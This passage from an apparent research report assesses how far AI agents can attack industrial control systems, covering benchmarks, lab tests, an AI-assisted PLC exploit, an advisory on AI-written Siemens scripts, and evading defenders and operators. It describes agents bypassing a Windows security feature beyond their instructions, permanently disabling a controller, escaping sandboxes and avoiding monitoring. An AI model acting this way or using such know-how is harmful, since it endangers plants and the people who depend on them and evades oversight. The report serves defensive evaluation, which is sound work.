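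Thomas also told reporters that AI "doesn't have the problem with patience" because it needs no food or sleep. This could matter, since E-ISAC and SANS rated long reconnaissance as the 2015 attackers' strongest capability. But an agent can't observe how a plant runs under particular conditions until those conditions occur. For example, if nobody has kept records of how operators run a heating network in very cold weather, the agent has to wait for winter to find out.

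### Understanding the process

*PLCBench* comes closer to testing knowledge of a process. Zhou and colleagues connected four commercial controllers to four simulated processes and ran five models on every combination, for 240 runs in total. They told the agent what the process was and what physical outcome to aim for, and let it see some readings. They withheld the controller's program and the list matching variables to equipment.

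In 98 runs, the agent never obtained a valid reading from the controller. In 137 of the other 142, it changed a variable in the control loop, so not having the list seldom stopped an agent that could communicate with the controller. Producing a lasting physical effect was harder, and agents did so in only 75 runs. Among the runs that changed a relevant variable, the success rate was 64.0% when the agent could see more of the process and 44.2% when it could see less, so information about the particular process evidently helps AI agents, much as it helps people.

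This only partly tests reconnaissance, because the researchers supplied the description of the process and used simplified simulations. The agents could also learn by trial and error, which might alert the operators in a working plant.

Researchers have repeatedly tested whether agents can map networks, and have tested a few times whether they can recognize industrial equipment. The Monterrey intruder's AI did both on a real network. For the third kind of reconnaissance, understanding the process, researchers have mostly assumed it was already done or given the agent a description to start from. None of these tests required an agent to collect a plant's drawings, settings and records, notice which were out of date, and work out how the plant behaves. Agents may be good at this, since models were already processing stolen files in bulk in Mexico. A fair test could give an agent a disorderly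 archive from a fictional plant and compare its predictions with those of a detailed simulation. The operators' habits would probably be the hardest part to work out, because many would not be in the archive.

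## Exploitation and access

Researchers have tested AI agents on exploitation far more than on any other stage of an attack, largely because a computer can grade the results. In a capture-the-flag task, a program only has to check whether the agent found the flag. Grading an agent's explanation of how a refinery works requires a refinery engineer, and a second engineer might grade it differently.

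Exploitation tasks are also easy to isolate. A test needs only one flawed program on one computer, which the tester can restore after a failed attempt. Researchers have published thousands of flaws in ordinary software, often with a fix that shows what was wrong. Browsers and open-source programs are especially convenient to test because anyone can download them along with their source code. Makers of industrial controllers seldom publish their source code, and a realistic test may need the physical device.

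### From a flaw to a way in

An attacker who crashes a program by sending it malformed data has found a flaw, but so far can only stop the program. To take control, they need an *exploit*, code or data that makes the program follow their instructions. Writing one is often harder than finding the flaw, because modern operating systems have protections against the obvious approaches, and an attacker may have to combine several flaws to get past them.

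An exploit that works on one device may only crash a similar one, because the two arrange their memory differently. Adapting the exploit takes less invention than writing it, but still requires close study of the new device. OT manufacturers sell families of similar controllers, and different products may share a flawed component, so an attacker who could adapt exploits easily would have many more targets.

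An attacker with a valid password can skip all of this and log in, as the intruders did in the Ukrainian blackouts of 2015 and 2016 and at the Polish wind and solar farms.

The main public benchmarks mostly measure skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, partly because a realistic test of password theft would need employees for the agent to deceive. Their results are therefore more relevant to how an agent might have helped Stuxnet's makers get into Windows computers than to how it might have helped the attackers in Ukraine, who stole passwords. Attackers hardly need an agent to try a default password.

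### AISI's time horizons

The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* summarizes results on many exploitation tasks as one number, the *time horizon*, which is the length of task that a model can complete with a chosen probability. A task's length is the time a human expert would need to complete it.

AISI first assigns each task in its "narrow cyber suite" a length, measured by how long a human expert would take to complete it. The tasks require finding and exploiting weaknesses in a self-contained target, using skills such as web exploitation and reverse engineering (working out how a program functions, usually without its source code). AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and relies on experts' estimates for the rest. It then runs the models on all the tasks and uses their success rates to estimate the task length at which each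 model would succeed 80% of the time.

For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes. The model could still solve some longer tasks, but less reliably. The figure is not the time the model spent working.

AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. This makes old and new models comparable but understates what the new ones can do. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens on its cyber ranges and thinks performance would probably keep improving beyond that. It also uses a simple harness, which lowers the scores further.

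In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, when models trained to reason at length before answering first appeared. Over a year, the two rates multiply the horizon by

2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8 and 2^(12/4.7) ≈ 5.9.

Two models then beat the faster trend. The suite has only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt within the token limit, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did the same for five. Going from 16 minutes to eight hours would take nearly five doublings, or about 23 months at 4.7 months each, but Mythos Preview came out less than a year after Sonnet 4.5. AISI doesn't know whether the two models began a new trend or were an isolated jump.

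The February estimate seems fairly solid. It stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from the software engineering results of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models.

The horizons of the newest models are much less certain. AISI has few human timings for the six longest tasks, and the longest is only 12 hours, so AISI can't tell from this suite where these models would start to fail. Without the token limit, they succeed too often for AISI to calculate a horizon. AISI's trend is good evidence that agents rapidly improved at isolated exploitation tasks, but it doesn't establish an upper limit on what the best agents can now do.

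A model that can complete long tasks on ordinary software can't necessarily complete equally long ones on industrial controllers, which probably appear much less in its training data. AISI cautions that the results don't show how models would perform against defended, real-world systems.

### Results from the developers

The system cards that AI developers published in 2026 to describe new models' abilities and risks show that finding flaws and exploiting them can improve at different rates. In July, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol could find flaws and pieces of exploits but couldn't carry out a complete attack on a hardened target by itself. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from the same month, the model found flaws at nearly the rate of the company's stronger Mythos 5 but was well behind at turning them into working exploits.

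According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic described this gap as deliberate, saying it had avoided training Opus 5 directly on offensive tasks. A low exploitation score may therefore reflect a training choice that another developer could make differently.

Older benchmarks had become too easy to measure this gap among the best models. Anthropic found that no public exploit benchmark was hard enough for Mythos Preview. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, Mythos Preview was much better than GPT-5.5 at developing exploits, but this was hard to see when both scored close to the maximum. Two new academic benchmarks, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, showed the difference. Anthropic worked with the researchers who produced them.

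ExploitBench soon became too easy as well. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, scored 100% on it and 42.4% on ExploitGym, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. Two months later, OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber, a model specialised for security. It scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, and OpenAI says it found 81 severe flaws in Firefox, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 48.5% on ExploitGym* (2026).

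Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, reports that the model substantially outperformed Opus 5 on both benchmarks and on tests based on Firefox and OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that searches open-source software for flaws. Mythos 5.2, which followed in November, is better still at discovering flaws, according to Kovacs (2026) in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*. Better discovery does not necessarily mean better exploitation, as Opus 5 had shown.

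OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls GPT-6 Astra the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. OpenAI puts a model at this level if it can either find previously unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems and build working exploits for them without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. Neither condition mentions industrial equipment, so the label doesn't establish that the model could attack a controller.

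OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) includes further tests for the Critical level. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) provides outside evidence on GPT-6.2 Astra. It reports that both models found their own way through a simulated network in which AISI had deliberately not planted a route.

GPT-6 Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench but more mixed results in an outside evaluation by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* includes results on FrontierCyber, a benchmark that uses real software and hardware with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the easy, medium and hard challenges, and it found and exploited several previously unknown flaws. But it left most of the medium and hard challenges unsolved, and neither model solved any at the top level. On a separate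 set of 22 smaller challenges, GPT-6 Astra solved 20 at least once when given repeated attempts.

FrontierCyber is probably a better guide to unfamiliar industrial equipment than ExploitBench, because some of its targets are physical devices and its challenges aren't guaranteed to have solutions. For an attacker who needs only one way in, a few successes on real products could be enough if one of those products controls network access to a plant.

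These results show what the models can do, but ordinary users have access to less of that capability. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same model, but Fable, which is open to everyone, has strong cybersecurity safeguards. OpenAI initially blocked exploit creation in GPT-6 Astra, and AISI tested OpenAI's models with their safeguards disabled.

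Safeguards can be particularly restrictive for work on controllers. Controller software usually comes as compiled programs, and Opus 5, for example, blocks searches for flaws in them, while later Claude models allow such searches in source code. The limits also change. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, and that Anthropic considers its safeguards as strong as before.

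### Adapting an exploit to another controller

In September 2026, the security company Forescout published an unusually detailed account of using AI against a real programmable logic controller (PLC). Its researchers already had a working exploit for one PLC and wanted to adapt it to a similar model from the same manufacturer. They had the second PLC and a copy of its firmware, but no source code, and no debugger on the device to show what its software was doing.

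A researcher worked with Claude Code, which could run analysis tools and test its code on the controller. The agent initially used Sonnet 4.6. When the researcher told it to find the target flaw, it found a different, possibly unknown one, which the team set aside. In a later session, the agent misread the firmware and wrote an exploit that didn't work, but its notes helped in the next session. With guidance to avoid dead ends, it then crashed the controller.

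Taking control was much harder. The first attempts failed, and the agent spent a lot of time on wrong hypotheses and irrelevant code. Several sessions exceeded the model's context, the amount of text it can consider at once. The researchers switched to Opus 4.6 with a larger context, told it to ask for help when it was unsure, and showed it exactly where the flaw was in the firmware. The agent and a researcher analysed the surrounding code together until the agent worked out why its exploit kept failing. Once it had basic control of the device, it took only 12 minutes to write two small programs that made the controller send harmless network messages.

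The researchers then asked the agent for a program to control the device remotely. While testing one version, the agent permanently disabled the controller.

An attacker who ruined a spare controller while practising would lose only the price of the device. In a working plant, the same mistake would end the attacker's access and probably lead an engineer to inspect the controller. That outcome could still be enough for an attacker who only wanted disruption, since the attackers at the Polish wind and solar farms disabled equipment on purpose.

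Forescout reports $535.74 in model fees and 8 hours and 32 minutes of session time, spread over several days. These figures cover only the final stage of the exploit, although ITPro's *Security researchers warn of AI-powered PLC attacks in wake of Siemens advisories* presents them as totals for the whole exploit. The fees also exclude the researcher's pay. Forescout concedes that the same researcher could arguably have done the job faster and more cheaply without AI, and kept the controller working. The experiment can't measure uplift because nobody repeated the work without AI for comparison.

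Daniel dos Santos, who leads the research team, told Cybersecurity Dive that the agent needed a researcher "to focus on what to exploit and how". A novice couldn't have provided that help, so the agent was assisting an expert, perhaps not very efficiently.

In RAND's re-test, by contrast, the same agent and models solved every hacking challenge without expert guidance. The tasks differed in many ways besides the equipment, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of working on a controller. It is still good evidence that success on ordinary computers doesn't transfer automatically to embedded ones (computers built into equipment).

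It is unclear how long this difference will last. Both models were well behind the frontier when Forescout published, and a newer one might have needed fewer hints. Forescout expects the cost and the expertise required to fall as models improve. That is reasonable given the progress on ordinary software, but a single exploit on one controller is not enough evidence of a trend.

### AI-written scripts for Siemens controllers

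On 19 August 2026, five US agencies (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA) warned in *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* that unnamed attackers were already using AI-generated scripts, disguised as legitimate monitoring tools, against Siemens controllers in the United States. This seems to be simpler work than Forescout's. The main targets include energy, water, chemical and food companies.

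The actors use AI to turn public information about known vulnerabilities into working scripts and to revise those scripts quickly. They also take advantage of default or weak passwords, so some of the activity may not involve exploiting a vulnerability. The agencies report that the actors are reading and changing data on controllers, not just looking for exposed ones.

According to the advisory, AI is "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to develop such tools. That is plausible for scripts like these, because writing them is ordinary programming with published information, which language models do well. The claim is less convincing if it also covers exploits like the one in Forescout's experiment, which involved much lower-level work on a device's memory and where the agent still depended on an expert. The agencies offer no measurement of how much time or expertise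 the attackers saved.

The agencies also don't attribute any outage or damage to the scripts. They judge the activity "likely" to be reconnaissance and preparation for later disruption, and list equipment damage and safety incidents among the possible effects of unauthorised access. The phrase "active threat" in the title fairly describes people who are testing tools on American controllers, but it doesn't mean that a plant has stopped.

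The advisory names no country or group. It appeared within weeks of the July attacks on water utilities, but the agencies don't say that the same people were responsible. They may know more than they can publish. Owners need to disconnect exposed controllers whoever is behind the scripts.

In *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools* (Greig, 2026), an article for The Record, Brian Proctor, the head of Frenos, calls the activity the first half of an operation and says that "the second half is cheap once the first half is done". He may be right about attackers who only want to stop a controller or lock its owner out. To cause a specific kind of physical damage, attackers would also need to understand the industrial process, and the advisory doesn't show that these attackers do.

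## Payload engineering and physical effects

The effort required for the second half of an attack depends on what the attacker wants to happen at the plant. Reports of "physical" attacks mix very different outcomes. In *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set*, Pogorelec (2026) writes that real attacks have already caused physical damage, citing flooding and lost pressure at American water utilities and a British gas-turbine plant that attackers knocked offline for four days. Flooding can ruin equipment, but a power plant can be offline for four days with its turbine unharmed, and an attacker needs to know much less to stop a turbine than to wreck one.

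### From a command to lasting damage

*Sending a command* means getting a controller to accept an instruction. The attacker needs a connection, permission and a format the controller can process. The command may still have no physical effect, because the machine may be out of service or the control loop may correct the change.

*Moving equipment* also requires the attacker to know which instruction operates which machine, and whether the machine will start under current conditions. The attacker doesn't need to know what the machine is for. An attacker who runs the town's pump for ten seconds has moved equipment, but nobody in the town will notice.

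*Interrupting a service* requires an effect that lasts until it reaches customers. In a water system, a full tank, a spare pump or an alert operator can maintain the supply, so the attacker has to outlast them or disable enough equipment at once. At the smaller Polish heat and power plant, the attackers stopped a steam turbine, but no customer lost heat or electricity.

*Causing lasting damage* means pushing equipment beyond its physical limits for long enough to break it. The attacker has to know those limits, how the process will respond as it approaches them, and what the plant's protections will do. Stuxnet's makers needed to understand centrifuge engineering and apparently rehearsed on working machines. Langner defines a cyber-physical attack as one against the equipment or process, not the control system, and argues that defenders also have to understand the physical weaknesses of their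 machinery.

Attackers don't have to pass through these levels in order. The July 2026 attackers took control away from water utilities largely by changing passwords and network addresses, without moving anything. A careless command can also break equipment, as when Forescout's AI agent permanently disabled the controller it was practising on. The levels describe how hard it is to get a chosen result, not how much harm an attack will do.

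In *PLCBench*, the test on real controllers and simulated processes, agents often changed a relevant variable without producing a lasting physical effect, even though the simulation was simplified.

### Safety systems, mechanical limits and manual operation

Chemical Processing's *When A Cyberattack Gets Physical* (2016) divides a plant's controls into the safety system and everything else, which differ in function and design. The safety system acts when a measurement crosses a limit, whether a stuck valve, a tired operator or an intruder caused the problem, so an attacker who wants to do damage can't rely on manipulating the ordinary controls alone.

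Safety systems usually protect a plant by stopping it, so an attempt to damage equipment may only interrupt operations, as happened in the two emergency shutdowns that exposed Triton. These systems make it much harder to destroy machinery but do little to stop an attacker who only wants an outage.

Software can't change mechanical limits. A relief valve opens at a set pressure, a metal stop keeps an arm from swinging too far, and a pump's size limits how much water it can deliver. Langner suggests such analogue safeguards as a last line of defence for high-value targets. They work only against hazards their designers foresaw, and only if somebody maintains them. The attack on the Israeli food producer damaged its refrigeration compressors despite whatever protections it had.

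Manual operation protects the service more than the machinery. Control Global's *What isn't understood about control system cyber security* describes a utility whose control software malware had completely overcome. The utility had to put staff in every substation and rebuild its systems, but the effects did not reach beyond the company. This fallback is expensive and requires enough people who still know how to run the equipment by hand. Some factories cannot switch to manual operation. *Consider the consequences*, a paper on limiting the physical impact of cyberattacks, points out that many products would be impossible to make without the speed and accuracy of computerised control.

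The protections may also be weaker in practice. Control Global argues that when companies moved responsibility for cybersecurity to their IT departments after the 11 September 2001 attacks, nobody took charge of securing the sensors, actuators and drives next to the machinery.

An AI agent can't override a mechanical relief valve through software, but it might help an attacker find out which protections a plant has and predict when they will activate. Within payload engineering, tests of AI would be most informative on these two tasks.

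### Replaying an attack on a simulated water plant

In January 2026, the US Department of Energy's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) published work in which an AI agent attacked a model of a water treatment plant. The purpose was defensive. After an attack, defenders usually receive a written description of it, and somebody has to recreate the attack before they can check that new protections would stop it. PNNL's *Generative AI Speeds up Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026) says that recreating an attack by hand can take weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars.

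A team led by the data scientist Loc Truong built an agent, ALOHA, on Anthropic's Claude. A defender types in a description of the attack, and ALOHA works out the steps, runs them and tries to fix any errors. The researchers gave it a good deal of help. ALOHA works with Caldera, MITRE's open-source software for rehearsing attacks, and according to Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure*, the team also wrote tools that made it easier for the model to act on a network. The target was a platform that PNNL runs for the US cybersecurity agency CISA. It combines computers with a physical process.

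The attack had more than 100 steps, and PNNL reports that the job took three hours instead of weeks. If "weeks" means at least two 40-hour weeks of one person's work, the agent was at least

80 / 3 ≈ 27 times faster.

This comparison is rough because PNNL estimated the time for human work and did not measure it in a trial. Anthropic also describes the three hours as the time taken to reconstruct the attack, while PNNL describes them as the time taken to defend the plant against it, which could include more work.

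One of the team's tools, meant to get past a Windows security feature, sometimes failed. In one run, Claude went beyond its instructions by noticing the failure and using a different known technique. The model was Claude Sonnet 4, tested in summer 2025, so current models would probably need less help.

But this example of resourcefulness involves Windows, not the water treatment process. Neither account describes what happened to that process, or any point at which the model had to predict its behavior. The study is good evidence that AI can speed up the many small steps of a known intrusion, but much weaker evidence about payload engineering.

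### Why copying is easier than designing

Someone rebuilding a past attack from its description starts with the hardest questions answered. The original attackers had to choose an effect, find a way to produce it and discard the ideas that failed, without knowing whether any would work. The person rebuilding it already knows that one sequence worked on that equipment.

Suppose a report records that intruders stopped a town's pump one evening and the taps ran dry. Repeating this takes one command at the right time, but the intruders first had to learn which pump mattered, how long the tank would last and whether the night staff would intervene. A list of their steps would not include this knowledge.

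Copying an attack from a written description can take some design work, because descriptions leave things out. PNNL says that ALOHA adapts attacks to particular hardware, software and environments. An agent that could adapt the physical part of an attack to a plant with different tanks and protections would be doing much of a designer's job. PNNL describes an easier task, in which ALOHA launches the rebuilt attack against the original target system in an isolated environment.

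Copying a known attack could still be dangerous where many sites have the same equipment, because an agent that can rebuild the attack in an afternoon would save the attacker from having to design a new one.

### Booz Allen's laboratory tests

Booz Allen gave its agents much less to start with. The consultancy ran the OT tests it reported in October 2026 in an isolated laboratory in Chantilly, Virginia, that stood in for a manufacturing plant. According to Pogorelec, the laboratory contained hundreds of IT and OT devices, including real controllers, a motor drive, sensors and a robotic arm, arranged in layered zones as in a working factory. The models met the objectives of all eight scenarios.

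The "equipment" was the robotic arm, which a model found, took administrative control of and moved in the last test. This was a physical effect on real hardware, and the model had to find its own way there. But an arm is built to move when it receives a command, so the result doesn't show that the model could have chosen a movement that would spoil a product or break the arm. The objective apparently didn't require that.

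The figure of just over 16 minutes comes from one run and covers the time from breaching the network's perimeter to acting inside the control zone. The headline of Townsend's article may well be right that the agents moved equipment "in minutes", but the 16-minute figure doesn't measure that. The test's rules also required the models to wait for a person's approval before doing anything physical.

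Otherwise the models had little help. The testers told them the boundaries of the subnets, the sections into which the network was divided, but gave them no code, engineering documents or guidance on OT. The models mapped the network, recognised equipment and wrote working exploits. They also recovered from mistakes. One model tried to change the operators' display, saw that nothing had happened, worked out that it had edited the wrong version and succeeded with another version. This is more impressive than the models' speed, because the ability to recover from surprises is a large part of what a novice lacks.

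The harness, meaning the software around the model, may explain some of the OT agents' success. Booz Allen had earlier tested 18 models on breaking into a live network, and only Claude Mythos finished. Constantin (2026) reports in *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* that a cheap harness then closed the gap. A good harness is a different kind of help from advice on OT, and the OT agents could have had the harness without the advice.

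The laboratory's firewalls, divisions between network zones and security software on individual computers slowed the models down or flagged unusual activity. One controller at first rejected a stop command, and in one run a local setting prevented a model from starting a motor remotely. The models often got around such obstacles by changing methods or routes. They relied mostly on default passwords and the devices' own protocols, so a plant that had changed its passwords might have delayed them longer.

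These were mainly protections for the network and its devices. The laboratory also had a protective relay, which cuts the power when it detects an electrical fault. One model recognised the relay as safety-critical and worked out a possible way to take control of it, but that plan does not show that the relay would have failed in a real emergency. Pogorelec describes no relief valve that the models had to overcome, and no operator who took over by hand. The tests therefore provide more evidence about the barriers to gaining control of a machine than about the safeguards that prevent damage once an intruder can operate it.

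Pogorelec writes that a single run combined work that used to require several specialists and take days. That is plausible for finding devices, researching them, writing exploits and fixing errors. Automating these tasks would save a lot of work for a team that already had a process engineer, and it might be all the help a group needed if it only wanted to stop production.

Booz Allen has a commercial interest in frightening results because it sells OT security services. Its *OT Cybersecurity for Business* advertises more than 500 completed OT security assessments and three OT laboratories that can demonstrate attacks and evaluate products. Outside replication would therefore be useful, though this interest is not a reason to dismiss the tests. In an article about another Booz Allen report on AI and hacking, CyberScoop noted that the company sells AI security tools but that the report's main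 conclusions agreed with those of independent experts.

Some of those experts, interviewed in *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026), think that AI is dramatically lowering the barriers to attacking OT, which used to demand expertise and effort that put many hackers off. Booz Allen's results support this view for reaching and operating unfamiliar equipment, but a different kind of evidence is needed to support it for causing lasting damage.

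### Can anyone test the design of a physical effect?

There is probably no public test of whether an AI agent can work out how to cause a chosen physical effect at a plant it has never seen. The closest tests each leave out an important part of that work.

| Test | What the agent received | Physical result | How much of the effect the agent designed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PNNL | A description of a known attack and ready-made tools | An attack replayed on a model water plant | Little or none, because the description supplied it |
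| Booz Allen, as told by Pogorelec | Subnet boundaries and an objective | A robotic arm moved | How to operate the arm, but apparently not what the movement should achieve |
| *PLCBench* | A description of the process, a target outcome and some readings | A lasting effect in 75 of 240 runs | Which changes would produce the outcome, in a simplified simulation |

*PLCBench* comes closest, because its agents had to connect a change in the controller to a result in the physical process, though they didn't have to choose that result.

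Other public measures cover only earlier stages of an attack. Booz Allen's Cyber Weapon Index scores how well models find flaws in real software and how far they get through an intrusion into a computer network. Alias Robotics' *Dragos OT CTF 2025* reports that the company's own AI agent finished in the top ten of a 2025 OT security contest run by Dragos. The capture-the-flag contest included controllers from several manufacturers and specialised industrial protocols, but finding a flag on industrial equipment is a different task from predicting what would break the equipment.

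Unpublished tests may go further. Dragos' *Frontier AI in OT Defense*, the announcement of a talk by the company's chief executive, Robert M. Lee, mentions his non-public work with frontier AI labs without describing what that work measured. The lack of a public score therefore offers little reassurance, but it isn't evidence that models have the skill.

Such a test would be hard to score. There may be many ways to produce a physical effect, and its designers won't have thought of them all. Few engineers know both the process and its protections well enough to grade the designs. Trying each design on real machinery would show whether it works, but could destroy a machine each time. Suitable test sites are also scarce. Anthropic notes that PNNL had physical systems and expertise that an AI company would not have had.

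A simulation is cheaper than real equipment. However, engineers usually build and check simulations against normal operation, for which they have plenty of data, and damage happens outside that range. An agent could therefore get a high score by exploiting an error in the simulation, or fail with a design that would have worked on the real equipment.

Luck is another problem, because an agent that tries enough random changes may eventually break something. The testers could require it to state beforehand what would happen. If each of three plants had ten equally likely outcomes, an agent that guessed would get all three right only

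(1/10)³ = 1 time in 1,000.

The plants would also have to be new, since a model may have read about a famous one in training.

Publishing the test would be hazardous because a successful answer would be a design for sabotage, which somebody might be able to use if the simulated plant resembled real ones. The scoring software could be more dangerous than the answers. A program that measures how badly an agent has damaged a plant would let an attacker rehearse, and the need to rehearse has been one of the main burdens of this stage. Keeping the plant and the answers secret would avoid these risks, but outsiders would then have to trust a score they couldn't check, often from a company that sells either the model or the defences.

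A safer test, built on a fictional plant's documents, would ask only about ordinary events, such as what happens when staff take a pump out for repair or why an alarm has sounded. Testers could publish much more of this test, and plant owners might also want the results. A low score would be fairly good evidence that the agent couldn't reliably design a particular kind of damage, but a high score would be harder to interpret because equipment near its breaking point may behave differently from equipment in ordinary use.

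## Concealment from defenders and operators

An attacker who knows how to wear out a machine may still need weeks to do it, and security staff or operators may notice in that time. Hiding from security staff takes general knowledge of computers and security products, but hiding the true state of the process from operators takes knowledge of the particular plant.

Some attackers need to hide from defenders but not from operators. The intruders behind the 2015 blackout in Ukraine hid from security staff for months but had no reason to deceive the dispatchers, because a blackout can't be hidden. Stuxnet's makers wanted centrifuges to fail slowly, so they had to deceive the operators as well.

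### Why false readings are hard to keep up

Operators rarely rely on a single number. Suppose the pump delivers 50 cubic metres of water an hour to the town's tank while the town draws 30. The tank should gain

50 − 30 = 20 cubic metres an hour.

If the screen shows a steady level, at least one of the three readings is wrong, and an operator can tell that without knowing which one. The level also follows a daily pattern, and a reading that breaks it will look odd to anyone who has worked there for a year. To deceive the staff for long, an attacker has to know what they consider normal and how the readings depend on one another, and a refinery may have thousands of readings.

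Changing what a display shows is much easier than making the false readings believable. In its article on the 2026 controller attacks in the United States, Help Net Security reported that operators "saw numbers the attacker chose", but not whether they believed them.

An independent measurement, such as a mechanical gauge on the side of the tank or a call from a resident whose taps have run dry, can expose even a believable deception. It has to reach people by a route the attacker doesn't control, so two sensors that report through the same compromised controller don't count as independent. Somebody also has to compare the measurement with the screen and take the difference seriously before the damage is done. Staff may assume the gauge is broken, much as the operators at the smaller Polish heat and power plant first blamed a contractor.

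### fast16, where the false numbers were the attack

In most sabotage, false readings hide damage that the attacker is doing by other means. The 2005 malware fast16 had no other damage to hide. It falsified engineers' calculations, and the harm would come later, when engineers relied on the wrong answers. It spread through Windows networks and operated no machinery, according to *fast16* (2026) by SentinelLABS, the research team of the security company SentinelOne.

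SentinelLABS could not identify all the programs that the Fast16 malware targeted. Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests* reports that Symantec later confirmed the malware was meant to undermine simulations of nuclear weapons tests. Its headline names Iran as the likely target. Schneier on Security's *Fast16 Malware* (2026) says the malware is almost certainly the work of a state, probably the United States. The code is good evidence of its makers' intent, but it can't show whether they delayed anyone's weapons programme.

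SentinelLABS's claim that fast16 came at least five years before Stuxnet is true if we count to Stuxnet's discovery in 2010. But Symantec's researchers think work on Stuxnet may have begun in November 2005, only a few months after the dates on fast16's files.

Fast16 doesn't fit neatly into the four stages, because payload engineering and concealment were the same task. The errors it introduced had to be large enough to affect engineers' decisions without looking so absurd that the engineers would search for a fault. Fast16's makers therefore had to know which wrong answers a specialist would accept. They also hid the malware well from security software. Somebody uploaded a copy to VirusTotal, a service that checks files against many antivirus products, nearly a decade before SentinelLABS published its findings, and only one product now flags it, with limited confidence.

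Repeating the calculation on a separate system would have exposed the sabotage, according to SentinelLABS, but the malware's ability to spread made this check less reliable. Suppose that each of three computers has a one in ten chance of infection from outside. If the malware can't move between them, the chance that all three give false results is

0.1³ = 1 in 1,000.

If it spreads from any one of them to the other two, the chance becomes

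1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27%.

These figures are invented, but they show why three computers on one network can be a worse check than a single computer that is not connected to it. A physical experiment would be better still, but engineers often use simulations because experiments are expensive or conspicuous.

### How well do agents avoid notice?

Public tests of AI agents cover only concealment from security staff and their tools. Irregular scores this skill separately, and its *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* says the evasion tasks include avoiding existing security and monitoring tools. Irregular reports that GPT-6 Astra averaged 52% on these tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 51%. Both models did clearly better on the other two groups of small challenges. GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on both, up from GPT-5.6 Sol's 94% on attacking networks and 85% on exploiting flaws. The two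 models came out only a couple of months apart, so their nearly identical evasion scores don't show that progress has stopped.

In *StealthBench*, Dawson and Wood (2026) tested whether agents work discreetly when the prompt doesn't mention stealth. They gave eight models 14 tasks that involved breaking into web applications, each with both a discreet and a reckless solution. Three AI judges then read the record of each run and voted on whether the agent had worked discreetly.

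The agents solved the task in 68.4% of 771 runs, but did so discreetly in only 43.8%. No model solved the task discreetly in more than 54% of its runs, counting those in which it failed the task. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, solved the task in 95 of 117 runs, and the judges rated about two thirds of those solutions discreet. Results depended heavily on the task. Agents solved one task discreetly in every run, but never did so on four others.

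Dawson and Wood's results reflect the agents' habits more than their abilities, since an attacker could instruct an agent to be discreet. Some of the faults, such as changing other users' accounts, matter more to a hired tester with a client to protect than to a criminal. No human expert checked the verdicts. The three judges mostly agreed with one another, but all were models that the benchmark also tested.

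*AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) includes tests of AI agents in eight simulated company networks with 156 computers in all. Some of these networks contain honeypots (decoys that report anyone who touches them), antivirus software, or a simulated defender that reacts to suspicious activity. UK AISI's ranges, by contrast, have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. Six AI systems each had up to 500 steps or two hours per task.

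The best system, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex harness, completed 31.7% of the tasks inside these networks. Agents sometimes recovered after antivirus software removed their tools, but they repeatedly triggered honeypots and left warnings in the logs. Liu and colleagues call stealthy and disciplined operation "an important open challenge".

The observation that the agents were noisy is useful, but the test doesn't score noise. It counts compromised computers, so an agent that sets off ten alarms can score as well as one that sets off none. The agents therefore had little reason to be quiet, and we can't conclude that they were unable to be. OpenAI and Anthropic have also released much stronger models since June 2026.

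### Adding an AI defender

An alarm matters only if somebody responds to it. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) compares the same attacks with and without AI agents defending the network. The attacker was always Claude Opus 4.6, and the defender was either Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a smaller model from the lead authors' company, Alias Robotics.

| Network | Without a defender | With an AI defender |
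|---|---|---|
| 6 computers | All 6 flags | 4 flags with one computer defended, none with all defended |
| 30 computers | 20 of 30 flags | 18 to 21 flags with one computer defended, none with all defended |
| Simulated company | 11 of 13 computers in about 4 hours | 6 of 13 in about 12 hours against Opus 4.6; 11 of 13 in under 5 hours against alias2-mini |
| Simulated healthcare provider and government agency | 16 computers, over about 48 hours in five sessions | None, against either defender |

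Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues summarise the attacker's success against defenders as 0–55%, but some of their results are worse for the defence. Protecting a single computer in the 30-computer network made almost no difference, and alias2-mini didn't reduce the number of computers compromised in the simulated company. Alias2-mini detected the attacker sooner than Opus 4.6, but later locked itself out of its own machine.

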